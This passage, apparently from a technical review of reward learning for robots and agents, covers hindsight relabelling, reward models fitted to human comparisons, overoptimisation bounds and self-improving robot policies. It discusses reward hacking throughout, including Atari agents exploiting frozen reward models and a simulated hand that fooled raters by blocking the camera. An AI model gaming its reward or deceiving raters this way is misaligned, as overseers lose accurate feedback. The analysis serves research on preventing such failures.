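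The correction needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, and its guarantee fails if the robot cannot observe something that affects the outcome. Extreme weights also make training unstable, so the team limited them, and a range of 1/1.3 to 1.3 worked best in their tests. In the example of A and B, however, that range would leave A at about 0.71, still ahead of B. With a range of ½ to 2, A would fall to 0.57 and the agent would choose correctly.

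Blier and Ollivier calculate the effect of reaching each goal within the update formula itself, so they don't need relabelled goals. Their method is unbiased even when outcomes are random, but its estimates are noisier. When Schramm and colleagues ran a version of it in the world with the freezing action, the noise limited its performance.

### When a model writes the new label

Recent robot policies, such as vision-language-action models, take camera images and a goal written as a sentence, and output movements. No simple formula turns the final state of a kitchen into a sentence describing what the robot just did, so researchers use a vision-language model to write that sentence.

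*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relabels failures while the policy is still training. The robot makes eight attempts at each instruction, and the standard algorithm GRPO reinforces the attempts that score above the average of the eight. If all eight fail, there is nothing to reinforce. The vision-language model then receives a randomly chosen failed attempt and a list of the objects in the scene. It can answer "Nothing" if the robot touched no object. Otherwise it writes a new instruction, such as "put the tape in the bowl" for a robot that should have put a green container there. In a second query, the model scores all eight attempts on the new instruction as a success (1), a failure (0) or unsure (0.5).

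Scoring all eight attempts also limits the survivorship bias, because those that did not put the tape in the bowl count as failures. Some bias seems to remain, since the model wrote the instruction to fit one of the attempts. If a lucky outcome happens one time in ten, the expected success rate in the group is (1 + 7 × 0.1)/8, or about 21%, rather than 10%.

Changing the instruction introduces a different bias, because the robot acted on one sentence but trains as if it had acted on another, under which it might have moved differently. An exact correction multiplies together a ratio of probabilities for every step so far, and over a long rollout the product shrinks to almost zero, with a median of about 2 in a trillion. Xu and colleagues therefore correct each step separately and accept a small error. The exact correction did worse than GRPO without relabelling.

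In simulation, their method matched the final performance of plain GRPO after 6 training steps instead of about 30. It also beat GRPO with progress scores from Robometer, the reward model that confused the two drawers in the study by Luo and colleagues. On a physical arm, the success rate for putting the green container in the bowl rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while plain GRPO reached 22%. A person judged whether the arm had completed the commanded task, so mistakes by the vision-language model could not inflate these figures. The initial policy often grabbed the tape whatever the instruction, and the method relabelled those attempts with sentences about tape.

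Unlike a box position read from a simulator, these labels can misdescribe what happened. Suppose the robot is told to open the middle drawer but opens the upper one, and the model labels the attempt "open the middle drawer". The relabelled data then record a success at the task the robot failed. Xu and colleagues include the original instruction in the prompt, which may bias the model towards this mistake, although they also tell it to rely on visual evidence and to check whether the object or its shadow moved. The second query offers some protection, but the same model answers it, and a model that confuses the drawers once will probably do so again.

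Several experiments show that the content of the labels matters. Giving the failed groups random rewards helped little. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" answer or the "unsure" answer reduced the benefit, and without "Nothing", rollouts in which the robot did nothing useful became positive examples. When the team shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts in a task about closing a microwave, success fell from 94% to 0%. Shuffling is an extreme case, so we can't tell from this result how much harm a model would do by mislabelling one attempt in ten. Using a much smaller vision-language model kept most of the gain, which suggests that the method tolerates some errors. It probably helps that the team keeps the original reward, from the simulator or a person, in the training objective and caps the influence of the relabelled part.

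Most language relabelling for robots uses existing recordings. Xu and colleagues cite DIAL and SPRINT, which write new instructions for robot datasets, and CAST (2025), which adds counterfactual ones. SOAR (2024) is closer to a closed loop, since a vision-language model proposes tasks and detects success on data the robot collects by itself. Relabelled recordings can also train a model to predict progress towards a goal. *Actions as Language* (2025) uses Google's Gemini model to split existing robot recordings into shorter pieces and describe each in words. Gemini receives the gripper's recorded movements as numbers, with an explanation of which direction is forward, left and up. It can therefore tell that the arm moved left, but it can't identify which drawer the arm opened from the movements alone.

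## Human comparisons of the agent's own behaviour

A relabelled rollout records which goal the agent reached, but not whether anyone wanted that goal. People can supply this information by watching the agent and judging its behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) made this practical for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people could practically watch. People compare short clips, which cover less than 1% of what the agent does.

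Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts and trains on the rewards that the reward model predicts. A program takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's rollouts and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The reward model keeps training on these answers. The policy therefore influences its own later rewards, because the clips people judge come from its behaviour.

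### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave much more consistent answers that way than when they scored clips with a number. To turn the answers into a reward, the method adds up the predicted rewards over each clip. If the sums for clips A and B are S(A) and S(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A) = exp(S(A)) / [exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B))]

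The Bradley–Terry model is a standard formula for paired comparisons that works much like Elo ratings in chess. If the rewards for behaviour A sum to 2 and those for behaviour B sum to 1, the formula predicts that the person will pick A about 73% of the time.

Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ(A) ln P(A) + μ(B) ln P(B)]

Here μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the person picks A, and both are 0.5 for a tie. The program throws away pairs that the person cannot compare. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so an unexpected answer changes the model more.

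The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding 5 to every reward would not change the predictions for clips of equal length, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, and the team shifts the average to zero. The team also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. This assumption lowers the 73% in the example to 71%. Without it, one wrong answer on an obvious pair could produce a huge loss.

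The choice of pairs also matters when labels are scarce. Christiano and colleagues train three reward models on different random samples of the labels, draw ten times as many pairs as they need, and keep the ones on which the models' predictions differ most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Results from a few hours of labelling

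The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks whose true rewards were known but hidden from the agent. With 700 human labels, agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Other agents learned from synthetic labels, produced by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. On most tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. Human labels did better than synthetic ones on a four-legged robot task, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

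Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels per game. Agents with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to ordinary training in BeamRider and Pong, but agents never did so in Breakout or Space Invaders, however many synthetic labels they had. With human labels, the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, and the team suspects that short clips of that game are too confusing to judge.

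The method also taught behaviour for which nobody had a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

### When the labelling stops

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The agents did poorly, and some of their behaviour was bizarre. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. The labels were synthetic, so human error can't explain the failure. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably contained little evidence about how much winning a point is worth. The learned reward may have ranked the beginner's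 rollouts fairly well, but it did not correctly rank those of the better player it helped to produce.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran the frozen-model experiment that Leike and colleagues later reproduced. Their reward model had much better data, because its labels came from an entire successful training run. In three of nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), an agent trained from scratch on the frozen model found loopholes and did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning. It did not do significantly better in any of the nine, although it had a fully trained reward model from the start. Labels that cover one agent's mistakes may therefore miss the next agent's, even on the same task.

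### A small average error can hide a large loss

A reward model can look accurate on past data and still lead the policy to the worst available behaviour. Suppose a robot's attempts at the middle drawer have three possible outcomes, with these invented numbers:

| Outcome | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer fully open | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
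| Drawer half open | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Handle broken off | 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |

The reward model's average error is 0.02. When two randomly drawn attempts have different outcomes, the model ranks them correctly 96% of the time. But a policy that maximises the learned reward breaks the handle every time. The average true reward falls from 0.745 in the data to 0, when it could have risen to 1.

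The average error does give some guarantee, but only in combination with the shares. If it is ε, the error on an outcome with share d can be at most ε/d. The loss compared with the best choice is then at most

ε/d(best) + ε/d(chosen)

which is 0.04 + 2 = 2.04 here. This guarantees nothing, since the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 whatever the policy chose, the average error would have to be under about 0.001, twenty times smaller than it is. For an outcome that never occurs in the data, no average error is small enough. In real tasks, nearly every possible rollout is absent from the data, so the designer has to rely on the reward model to generalise.

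In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse rewards fitted to human comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that the dataset is fixed in advance. They prove that the error of the standard fit, weighted by how much the data cover each combination of features, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. Yet for every n above 1, there are cases in which the policy that picks the action with the highest learned reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less reward than the best policy.

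If an action appears in only one comparison and wins it, fitting the reward model pushes the action's estimated reward as high as the model allows. This can be a large overestimate, because under the Bradley–Terry model an action whose true reward is 1 lower than its competitor's still wins 27% of the time. Thousands of comparisons between other actions do not correct the error. Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means marking down actions that are rare in the data. They prove that the policy's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, provided the data cover the relevant actions well enough.

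*Correlated Proxies* gives a bound that also applies to rewards written by hand. Write J₁ and J₂ for the average true and learned reward, π₀ for the policy that produced the data, and σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations of the two rewards in those data. If the two rewards have a correlation of r in the data, then for any policy π

[J₁(π) − J₁(π₀)]/σ₁ ≥ (1/r) × {[J₂(π) − J₂(π₀)]/σ₂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)}

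The term χ² measures how far π's behaviour has moved from the data. It is the ratio of each action's share under π to its share in the data, averaged over π's behaviour, minus 1. The theorem requires that r is positive and that π takes only actions that π₀ also took.

In the drawer example, r is about 0.73, which looks reasonably good. For the policy that always breaks the handle, χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, and the bound allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.85. It actually falls by 0.745. For a policy that always opens the drawer fully, χ² is only 1, and the bound guarantees a small improvement.

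This suggests training on J₂(π) − λ√χ² instead of J₂ alone, with λ = σ₂√(1 − r²), or about 0.19 in the example. Always breaking the handle now scores 0.10, and always opening the drawer scores 0.81. The highest score, 0.86, goes to a policy that fully opens the drawer 92% of the time and breaks the handle 8%. Its average true reward is 0.92, up from 0.745, but it breaks the handle eight times as often as before. A designer would also need to know r to set λ exactly, and r depends on the true reward.

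Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached helped in experiments. In a simulator of patients with diabetes, the proxy reward emphasised the cost of insulin over the patients' health. Training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward from −72.6 to −599.0 (in thousands), while training with the penalty raised it to −47.6. A similar penalty on changes in the policy's individual actions left it at −74.8, because small changes in dosing added up to very different glucose levels. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains on a pessimistic lower bound for the true improvement.

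The decline was already familiar from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges to label data for smaller reward models, then trained policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose and then fell, following the curve d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model, and β was lower when that model was bigger, which delays the fall. Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of splitting training into k rounds with fresh labels. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the score at a given d increases by βd log k, so the peak is k times as far from the initial policy and k times as high. They expect this to fail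 beyond some number of rounds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train no separate reward model.

### How much do fresh labels help?

The theorems above concern a fixed dataset, but people can keep labelling new clips as the policy changes. Once the robot starts to break handles, broken handles appear in the clips and people can mark them down. In the original data of the drawer example, only about 2% of random pairs (14 in 700) show a broken handle next to a different outcome. If the policy now breaks the handle half the time, half of all new pairs do. The new labels therefore cover the mistake that the policy is exploiting, without anyone having to predict it.

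If the robot breaks the handle every time, each new pair of clips shows two broken handles and the person can only rate them equal. The person has to catch the mistake before the policy settles on it, or the program has to pair new clips with older ones. The robot also has to break some handles before anyone can object, which does no damage in a simulator but could be expensive in a kitchen.

In Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when labelling had stopped. When labelling continued, the game score sometimes dropped while the learned reward rose, especially if the labels contained errors, but the drop was temporary. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and the rest spread over 50 million steps, or roughly one every 8,000 steps. With about 1,100 labels, the agents still beat pure imitation of human players in at least six of the nine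 games. However, these agents had human demonstrations to start from, and most of the labels were synthetic. The totals cover whole training runs, so we can't infer from them how many labels it takes to close a particular loophole.

The timing of labels may matter as much as their total number. Christiano and colleagues collect labels more slowly as training goes on, because the reward model needs a good start. On their Atari schedule, the rate after 50 million frames is about one-eleventh of the initial rate, so a loophole that the agent finds late would get fewer labels than one it finds early, over the same amount of training.

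Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, reduced the number of labels by changing what happens before the first one. An untrained policy twitches at random, and a person learns little from comparing two clips of twitching. They therefore let the agent explore for 10,000 steps with an intrinsic reward,

r = log ‖s − s(k)‖

where s is the current state and s(k) is its k-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited. The reward is high for states unlike earlier ones, so the first clips people see show a variety of movements. In these experiments the state was a simulator's description of the robot. With camera images, the bonus would probably run into the noisy television problem.

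The method also reuses old experience. The stored rewards come from earlier versions of the reward model, so the program recalculates all of them whenever the model changes. On a four-legged robot, this recalculation improved performance considerably, and the early exploration improved it further. Choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty also helped on that robot but not on simpler ones, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no benefit from it in Atari.

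With 1,400 synthetic labels, Lee and colleagues matched the performance of training on the true reward in three locomotion tasks, while the earlier method fell short of its own benchmark even with 2,100. They also acted as raters themselves. The standard hand-written reward for a simulated two-legged walker gave top scores to an agent that walked on one leg, and 200 human comparisons were enough to teach the agent to use both. Teaching a backflip took 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017, although the raters were experts on the method.

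Ordinary users may not do as well. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave 400 labels, 20 per 10,000 steps, while a simulated arm learned to open a window. PEBBLE performed poorly with so few labels. The paper's method, which starts from a rough hand-written reward and uses the labels to improve it, learned faster and succeeded more often. But the volunteers also saw each clip's total reward as a guide, so their answers were not independent judgements of the video.

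*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses settings where people score an agent in real time and then leave. Such scores drift and differ between people, so the method converts scores given close together in time into comparisons and combines the reward models of several raters. The agent then continues to train on the combined model without human feedback. In tests, the method made this continued training more effective, but the Atari agents found their loopholes under the same condition, when they trained without new human feedback.

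A person often supervises a physical robot anyway, to prevent accidents. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses that person's interventions as feedback on three manipulation tasks with a Franka arm, a common research robot. When the gripper moves towards an unsafe position, an operator takes over and corrects it, and the method treats the correction as a preference for the operator's behaviour over the robot's. The feedback therefore arrives when the robot is behaving badly, with no separate labelling session. A sparse reward still covers whether the robot completes the task, so the human feedback mainly covers how it should do so.

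### What the raters cannot see

Fresh labels only help with mistakes that raters can see. The standard rewards for the simulated robots in the 2017 experiments include a penalty for using large forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because forces don't show up on video, so comparing clips could not have taught it. Raters watching a drawer robot would similarly be unable to tell a gentle pull from one that is slowly loosening the handle.

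Raters were told to judge only what they saw happen in the short clip and, for Atari, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This keeps the labels consistent, but a rater can't penalise damage that happened before the clip or credit a move that helps only after the clip ends. Some raters in the study by Ibarz and colleagues tried to make up for this by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", the study's term for places where the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless movements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human raters also penalised dying, which the game score does not, so part of the gap between human and synthetic labels came from different criteria.

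In the best-known failure of this kind, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but, according to OpenAI, placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters approved, and the reward model learned to predict their approval, so it was accurate when measured against the labels. Gao and colleagues note that their scaling laws do not account for this gap between how people label behaviour and what they want.

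More labels from the same camera would have made the problem worse by rewarding the false grasp again. The arrangement also fails the influence test, because an empty hand gets a different label depending on where the robot puts it relative to the camera. Trial and error is enough to produce this, without the deliberate manipulation of raters that some theorists worry about. The team solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that raters could judge depth, but someone first had to notice that the hand was empty, which the raters couldn't tell from the video.

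## Robots that practise against their own progress estimates

People can compare a few thousand clips, but robots that practise all day need a score for every movement. Recorded demonstrations contain such a score without further labelling, because at any moment in a recording, a program can count the steps the demonstrator still needed to reach the goal. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict this count, and robots then practise with the prediction as their reward. Nobody writes a reward for the task or labels the practice attempts, so the method depends on how accurately a network trained only on demonstrations can score a robot that is still learning. The team completed the project at Google DeepMind in April 2024 and published it in September 2025.

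### Turning demonstrations into a reward

The first stage of the method trains PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on recordings of demonstrations. Each example contains an observation o, the action the demonstrator took next, and a goal g that the same recording reached some steps later. The model learns to output the action, which is ordinary imitation, and the number of steps left before the goal. Most of the experiments use LanguageTable, in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table and the goals are sentences about where a block should go. For LanguageTable, the model predicts the number of steps left as a probability distribution over 50 bins that cover 0 to 100 steps. The mean of this distribution is d(o, g), the expected number of steps left.

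The second stage uses two copies of the trained model. One becomes the policy and keeps learning. The other stays frozen and scores the policy's attempts. When an action changes the observation from o to o′, the reward is

r = d(o, g) − d(o′, g)

The robot earns 3 if the estimate falls from 8 to 5, and loses 3 if the estimate rises back to 8. A robot that works at the demonstrators' average pace earns 1 per step.

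The frozen copy also detects success, ending the rollout as soon as d falls to a very small threshold. Without this rule, much of the data would show a robot resting at the goal. The team found the threshold much more reliable than training the model to predict directly whether the task was complete.

The policy learns through REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms. For each step of a rollout, REINFORCE adds up the later rewards with a discount of 0.9. It makes the action taken at that step more likely if this return is positive and less likely if it is negative. After 16 updates, the program discards the data and the robots collect new rollouts with the updated policy.

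### The demonstrators' value function

A value function gives the return that a particular policy can expect from each state. Suppose every step costs 1 until the goal is reached. Demonstrators who need d more steps then have the value V(o, g) = −d(o, g), and the reward becomes

r = V(o′, g) − V(o, g)

Adding and subtracting γV(o′, g), where γ is the discount, gives the identity in the paper:

r = (1 − γ)V(o′, g) + [γV(o′, g) − V(o, g)]

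The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping, with the demonstrators' value as the potential. For rollouts that end at the goal, it does not affect which policy is best. The remaining term, (1 − γ)V(o′, g), gives a higher reward in states from which the demonstrators would have finished sooner. With a discount of 0.9, this term is −3 in a state from which they needed 30 more steps and −1 in a state from which they needed 10.

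Over a rollout of n steps, the rewards add up to

R = d₀ − (1 − γ)[d₁ + γd₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹dₙ] − γⁿdₙ

where d₀ is the estimate at the start and dₙ the estimate at the end. (The paper omits the last term, which is zero after a success and tiny after a long rollout.) The weights on the later estimates add up to 1. The return is therefore the starting estimate minus a weighted average of the later ones, and about 65% of the weight falls on the first ten steps.

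This explains why the robot tends to stay near states that the demonstrators handled well. For example, a robot might be able to push a block across the open table or along the edge. If the demonstrators were slow and clumsy at the edge, the estimates there are high, so that route earns less reward, even if this robot could manage it quickly. The bias is useful because it favours states that the model has seen many examples of. It also discourages solutions that are better than the demonstrators' but pass through states where the demonstrators struggled.

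The robot can still outperform its demonstrators. In a toy version of the problem, the demonstrations show a point visiting five unnecessary waypoints before going to its target. A policy trained by imitation copies the detours, but practice with the progress reward soon makes its paths nearly direct.

However, the identity assumes that d is the time the demonstrators would have needed. In a state that no demonstrator visited, the network has to extrapolate d, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the result will be high. Every training example also has a goal that the recording reached, so the model is never trained on unreachable goals. On LanguageTable it can't predict more than 100 steps, so even if the goal is unreachable, the model can at worst predict that reaching it will take a long time.

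### Can the robot earn reward by going in circles?

A robot rewarded for progress might approach the goal, back away and approach it again. The table shows the reward this would bring from a starting estimate of 8, along with some alternatives.

| What happens | Readings of d | Return without a discount | Return at a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot reaches the goal | 8, 5, 0 | 8 | 7.5 |
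| It stops part of the way there | 8, 5, 5, 5, … | 3 | 3 |
| It moves back and forth | 8, 5, 8, 5, … | 0 per round trip | about 1.6 |
| The model misreads one moment as success, but the rollout continues | 8, 5, 0, 5, 5, … | 3 | 3.45 |
| The same misreading ends the rollout | 8, 5, 0 | 8 | 7.5 |

Without a discount, only the first and last readings matter, so a round trip earns nothing. With a discount of 0.9, moving back and forth between 8 and 5 earns 3 − 2.7 + 2.43 − …, which is 3/1.9 or about 1.6, because each loss counts slightly less than the gain before it. But the robot would earn more by stopping at 5, and far more by finishing. From 5, the move back to 8 has a return of about −1.6, so REINFORCE makes that move less likely.

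Loops are therefore not much of a problem. A false reading is more serious, as the last two rows show. Suppose the arm briefly blocks the camera and the estimate drops to 0. If the rollout continued, the estimate would return to 5 and the robot would lose most of the gain. But the success detector ends the rollout at that moment, so the robot keeps the full 7.5, as if it had succeeded. The detector can't catch the mistake because it relies on the same estimate. A robot that opened the wrong drawer would also earn 7.5 if the model's estimates were 8, 5, 0.

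The set-up fails the influence test even though the scoring copy is frozen, because the same outcome can look closer to success when the robot's arm blocks the camera's view.

### What practice achieved

The LanguageTable dataset contains 181,020 human recordings with 78,623 different instructions. In simulation, Ghasemipour and colleagues trained models on 10%, 20% or 80% of it, then let them practise moving one block to another, with three random seeds for each size. The paper's main comparison appears to come from these runs. Practice that added 10% to the robot time raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, whereas eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. It probably helped that the practising policy could specialise in one kind of task, while the other policies had to imitate demonstrations of many kinds.

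Practice raised the success rate on physical robots from about 62–63% to 87–88%, whether the model started with 20% or 80% of the demonstrations. Each run took about 20 hours on three or four robots and increased the number of block-to-block episodes by about 3%. The paper does not describe how the team judged success on the physical robots. If the team used the model's own success detector, false successes would have raised both the reward and the reported success rate.

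The team also tested how much the reward depends on PaLI's pretraining on images and text. It gave every robot the same starting policy and changed only the model that computed the reward. One reward model had the full pretraining, another combined vision and language parts trained separately, and a third started from random weights. All three learned from the same demonstrations. The fully pretrained model gave the best results at every dataset size. With 20% of the demonstrations, it produced better policies than the separately trained model did with 80%. The randomly initialised model gave erratic results and hardly any improvement when demonstrations were scarce. This is good evidence that pretraining helps the reward model rank the robot's practice attempts, which look different from the demonstrations.

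The reward also worked in situations further from the demonstrations. A model trained on real recordings practised in the simulator, where everything looks different, and its success rate rose from about 22% to 59%. In another test, the team replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which appears nowhere in the dataset and spins when the arm pushes it in the wrong place. After about eight hours on two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%, and the arm learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

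The paper presents this as learning a new skill. The pushing technique is new, but the policy already succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time before it practised with the banana, and the dataset includes instructions to move blocks to named parts of the table. The result shows that the progress estimate can carry over to a new object. It is weaker evidence that the method could teach a robot a task it can't do at all.

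### Where the estimate fell short

Some of the model's judgements were subtle. In one simulated task, a two-armed robot, Aloha, inserts a peg into a socket. The model's estimate of how far the robot was from finishing changed as soon as the socket began to slip, although the slip was barely visible in one of the four camera views. When the robot had picked up the peg at an angle that made insertion impossible, the estimate stayed high, then fell when the robot dropped the peg, which gave it a chance to pick the peg up properly.

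But the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the team added a small bonus to the reward whenever the simulator's state confirmed success. With the bonus, training on 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice episodes produced a better policy than training on 10,000 demonstrations alone. A physical robot would need another sensor, or a person, to supply the bonus.

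Ghasemipour and colleagues describe failures outside the demonstrations as a key challenge for rewards of this kind. The peg dataset, for example, contains only successful attempts, so the model may never have seen a state from which the task has become impossible, and no recording shows how to recover from it. They suggest also training the estimate on labelled rollouts collected from the robot itself.

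They also found that success rates can fall if practice continues after they peak. They suspect that the policy over-optimises the reward but haven't established the cause. The pattern resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in language models. In the simulated block experiments, the team stopped training when the success rate, not the reward, seemed to level off.

Choosing which version of the model to use raised a similar problem. During the first stage, the team saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different points in training. It usually picked the checkpoints with the lowest prediction error on held-out recordings, choosing separately for the policy and the progress estimate. For the peg task, the policy with the lowest error, after 5,000 to 10,000 training steps, performed badly. Training for 100,000 to 300,000 steps greatly improved its success rate,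 even though its prediction error rose. The team still chose the progress estimate by its prediction error on demonstrations, which is weak evidence of its accuracy in states that only a practising robot reaches.

One human operator watched all the LanguageTable robots. The operator gave no labels, but put blocks back when they fell off the table, rearranged the blocks if nobody had done so for a few minutes, and could end an attempt if a robot got into a bad position. These resets also kept the robots in situations that resembled the demonstrations, where the progress estimate is most reliable.

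In an unfinished experiment, another model looked at the table and proposed instructions for the robot to practise, an idea that SIMA 2 later applied in games. Success rates seemed to improve on all tasks, but some operators had set up the robots incorrectly, and the team left the experiment out of its main results.

### Labels from people in π\*0.6

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence train their vision-language-action model's progress estimate on failures as well. This adds examples of the robot never finishing the task, which demonstrations lack. Each attempt gets a success or failure label. Every step before the last earns a reward of −1, and the last step earns 0 after a success or a large penalty after a failure. The model's value function learns to predict the total reward from each state onward. It again estimates the number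 of steps left when the robot is likely to succeed, but its prediction drops far lower when the attempt is likely to fail.

The method, called RECAP, uses the value function to judge each action by what happens over the next 50 steps. Leaving aside the rescaling of the values, and as long as success is likely and the attempt does not end within those steps, this judgement, the advantage, is

A = [d(now) − d(50 steps later)] − 50

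This is the undiscounted progress reward of Ghasemipour and colleagues minus the time the robot took. A robot that moves back and forth makes no progress and gets a reward of −50.

The program then marks each action as positive or negative, with the cut-off usually set so that about 40% of the data from the latest rollouts count as positive. The policy trains on all the data with these marks. When the robot is operating, the policy receives the positive mark and produces the kind of action that had that mark in training. Failed attempts are therefore still useful, because they help the policy learn the difference between positive and negative actions. After each round of practice, the team retrains the value function on all the data collected so far, starting from the pretrained version each time to help avoid drift.

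Amin and colleagues write that their system relies on human labelling for its reward feedback, and they train on failures as well as successes. Human raters also judged the attempts from which the team calculated its success rates. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) contradicts the original paper by stating that a vision-language model labels the attempts and that the method discards the failures.

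With data from practice, π\*0.6 completed more than twice as many espresso and varied laundry tasks per hour, and its failure rate on them roughly halved. Part of this gain came from experts who took over during some attempts to correct the robot. The program automatically marks their actions as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team used two rounds of 300 labelled attempts each, without corrections, and the robot still folded about 50% more items per hour.

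In another experiment, the robot often folded a T-shirt incorrectly when the shirt started in a particular position. The team counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot met this standard 97% of the time. The human labels gave the robot information about the designers' objective that its earlier training had not. A frozen progress estimate could have provided this information only if it already scored a badly placed collar as unfinished work.

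The robot's behaviour helps to shape the retrained value function, but the human labels correct any new failure that the raters notice.

### Finding successes the policy can't yet produce

A robot that practises alone mostly repeats what it can already do. Several recent systems change which attempts enter the training data and use success or failure as the reward or filter instead of a frozen progress estimate.

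*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that freezes a large policy and trains a small network to add limited corrections to its movements. The reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. Once the small network is reliable, the large policy acts alone for a random number of steps before the corrections begin. The recordings therefore show how to recover from situations that the large policy's own actions produce, and the large policy then learns by imitating these recordings. On three sets of simulated tasks, this raised one policy's average success rate from 93.4% to 97.2% and another's from 91.8% to 99.2%.

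A human operator has a larger role in *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026). One of its policies succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of the failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. If starting positions had been chosen at random, the operator would therefore have spent most of the time on positions the robot could already handle. In each round, Mulligan starts some attempts from positions where the robot has just failed and the rest from positions far from any it has tried.

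The operator takes over when something goes wrong. After a serious mistake, the operator resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task, because picking up a dropped object doesn't teach the robot to carry it without dropping it. Ankile and colleagues add a value function, trained on failures as well as successes, that chooses among the movements the policy proposes. Across three physical tasks, the combination raised the final success rate by 10 to 34 percentage points over a standard method that learns from corrections. The study used 2,550 blinded test episodes. During data collection, the robot completed 98% of the tasks with the operator's help.

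Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*, replace the operator with a frozen vision-language model that gives instructions. They noticed that policies often stall partway through a long task even though they can perform the next part of it. From a stalled state, 97% of further attempts made no progress within 320 steps. Giving the policy the correct next instruction, chosen by a program that could read the simulator's state, made it 4.6 times as likely to complete the next part. The gain was only 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to 13%, so most attempts still failed.

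During data collection, the vision-language model picks each next step from a prepared list based on the scene. The program keeps only the attempts that complete the whole task, replaces the step-by-step instructions with the original task instruction, and trains the policy on the result. The policy then works without the vision-language model. On 18 simulated kitchen tasks, its success rate rose from 47.4% to 56.8% when the vision-language model had used only camera images, and to 59.3% when it had used a text description of the simulator's state. Training on successes that the policy had achieved alone raised the rate to 51.9%.

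The image-based coach was unreliable. When it stayed in control during testing, the original policy's success rate fell from 47.4% to 41.9%, because the coach also interrupted attempts that would have succeeded. Its mistakes did little harm during training because the simulator checked every attempt and failed ones were kept out of the policy's training data. Tao and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. On a physical robot, a person or a success detector would have to check the attempts, and any failures the detector labelled as successes would enter the training data.

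## SIMA 2: one model family sets the tasks and scores the attempts

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games, can practise on tasks made up by one Gemini model while another scores its attempts. In the coaching study by Tao and colleagues, by contrast, people wrote the list of instructions and a simulator checked every attempt. DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025 and published a technical report the following month. The agent is itself a version of Gemini, so one model family supplies the tasks, the behaviour and the reward.

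### Three models in a loop

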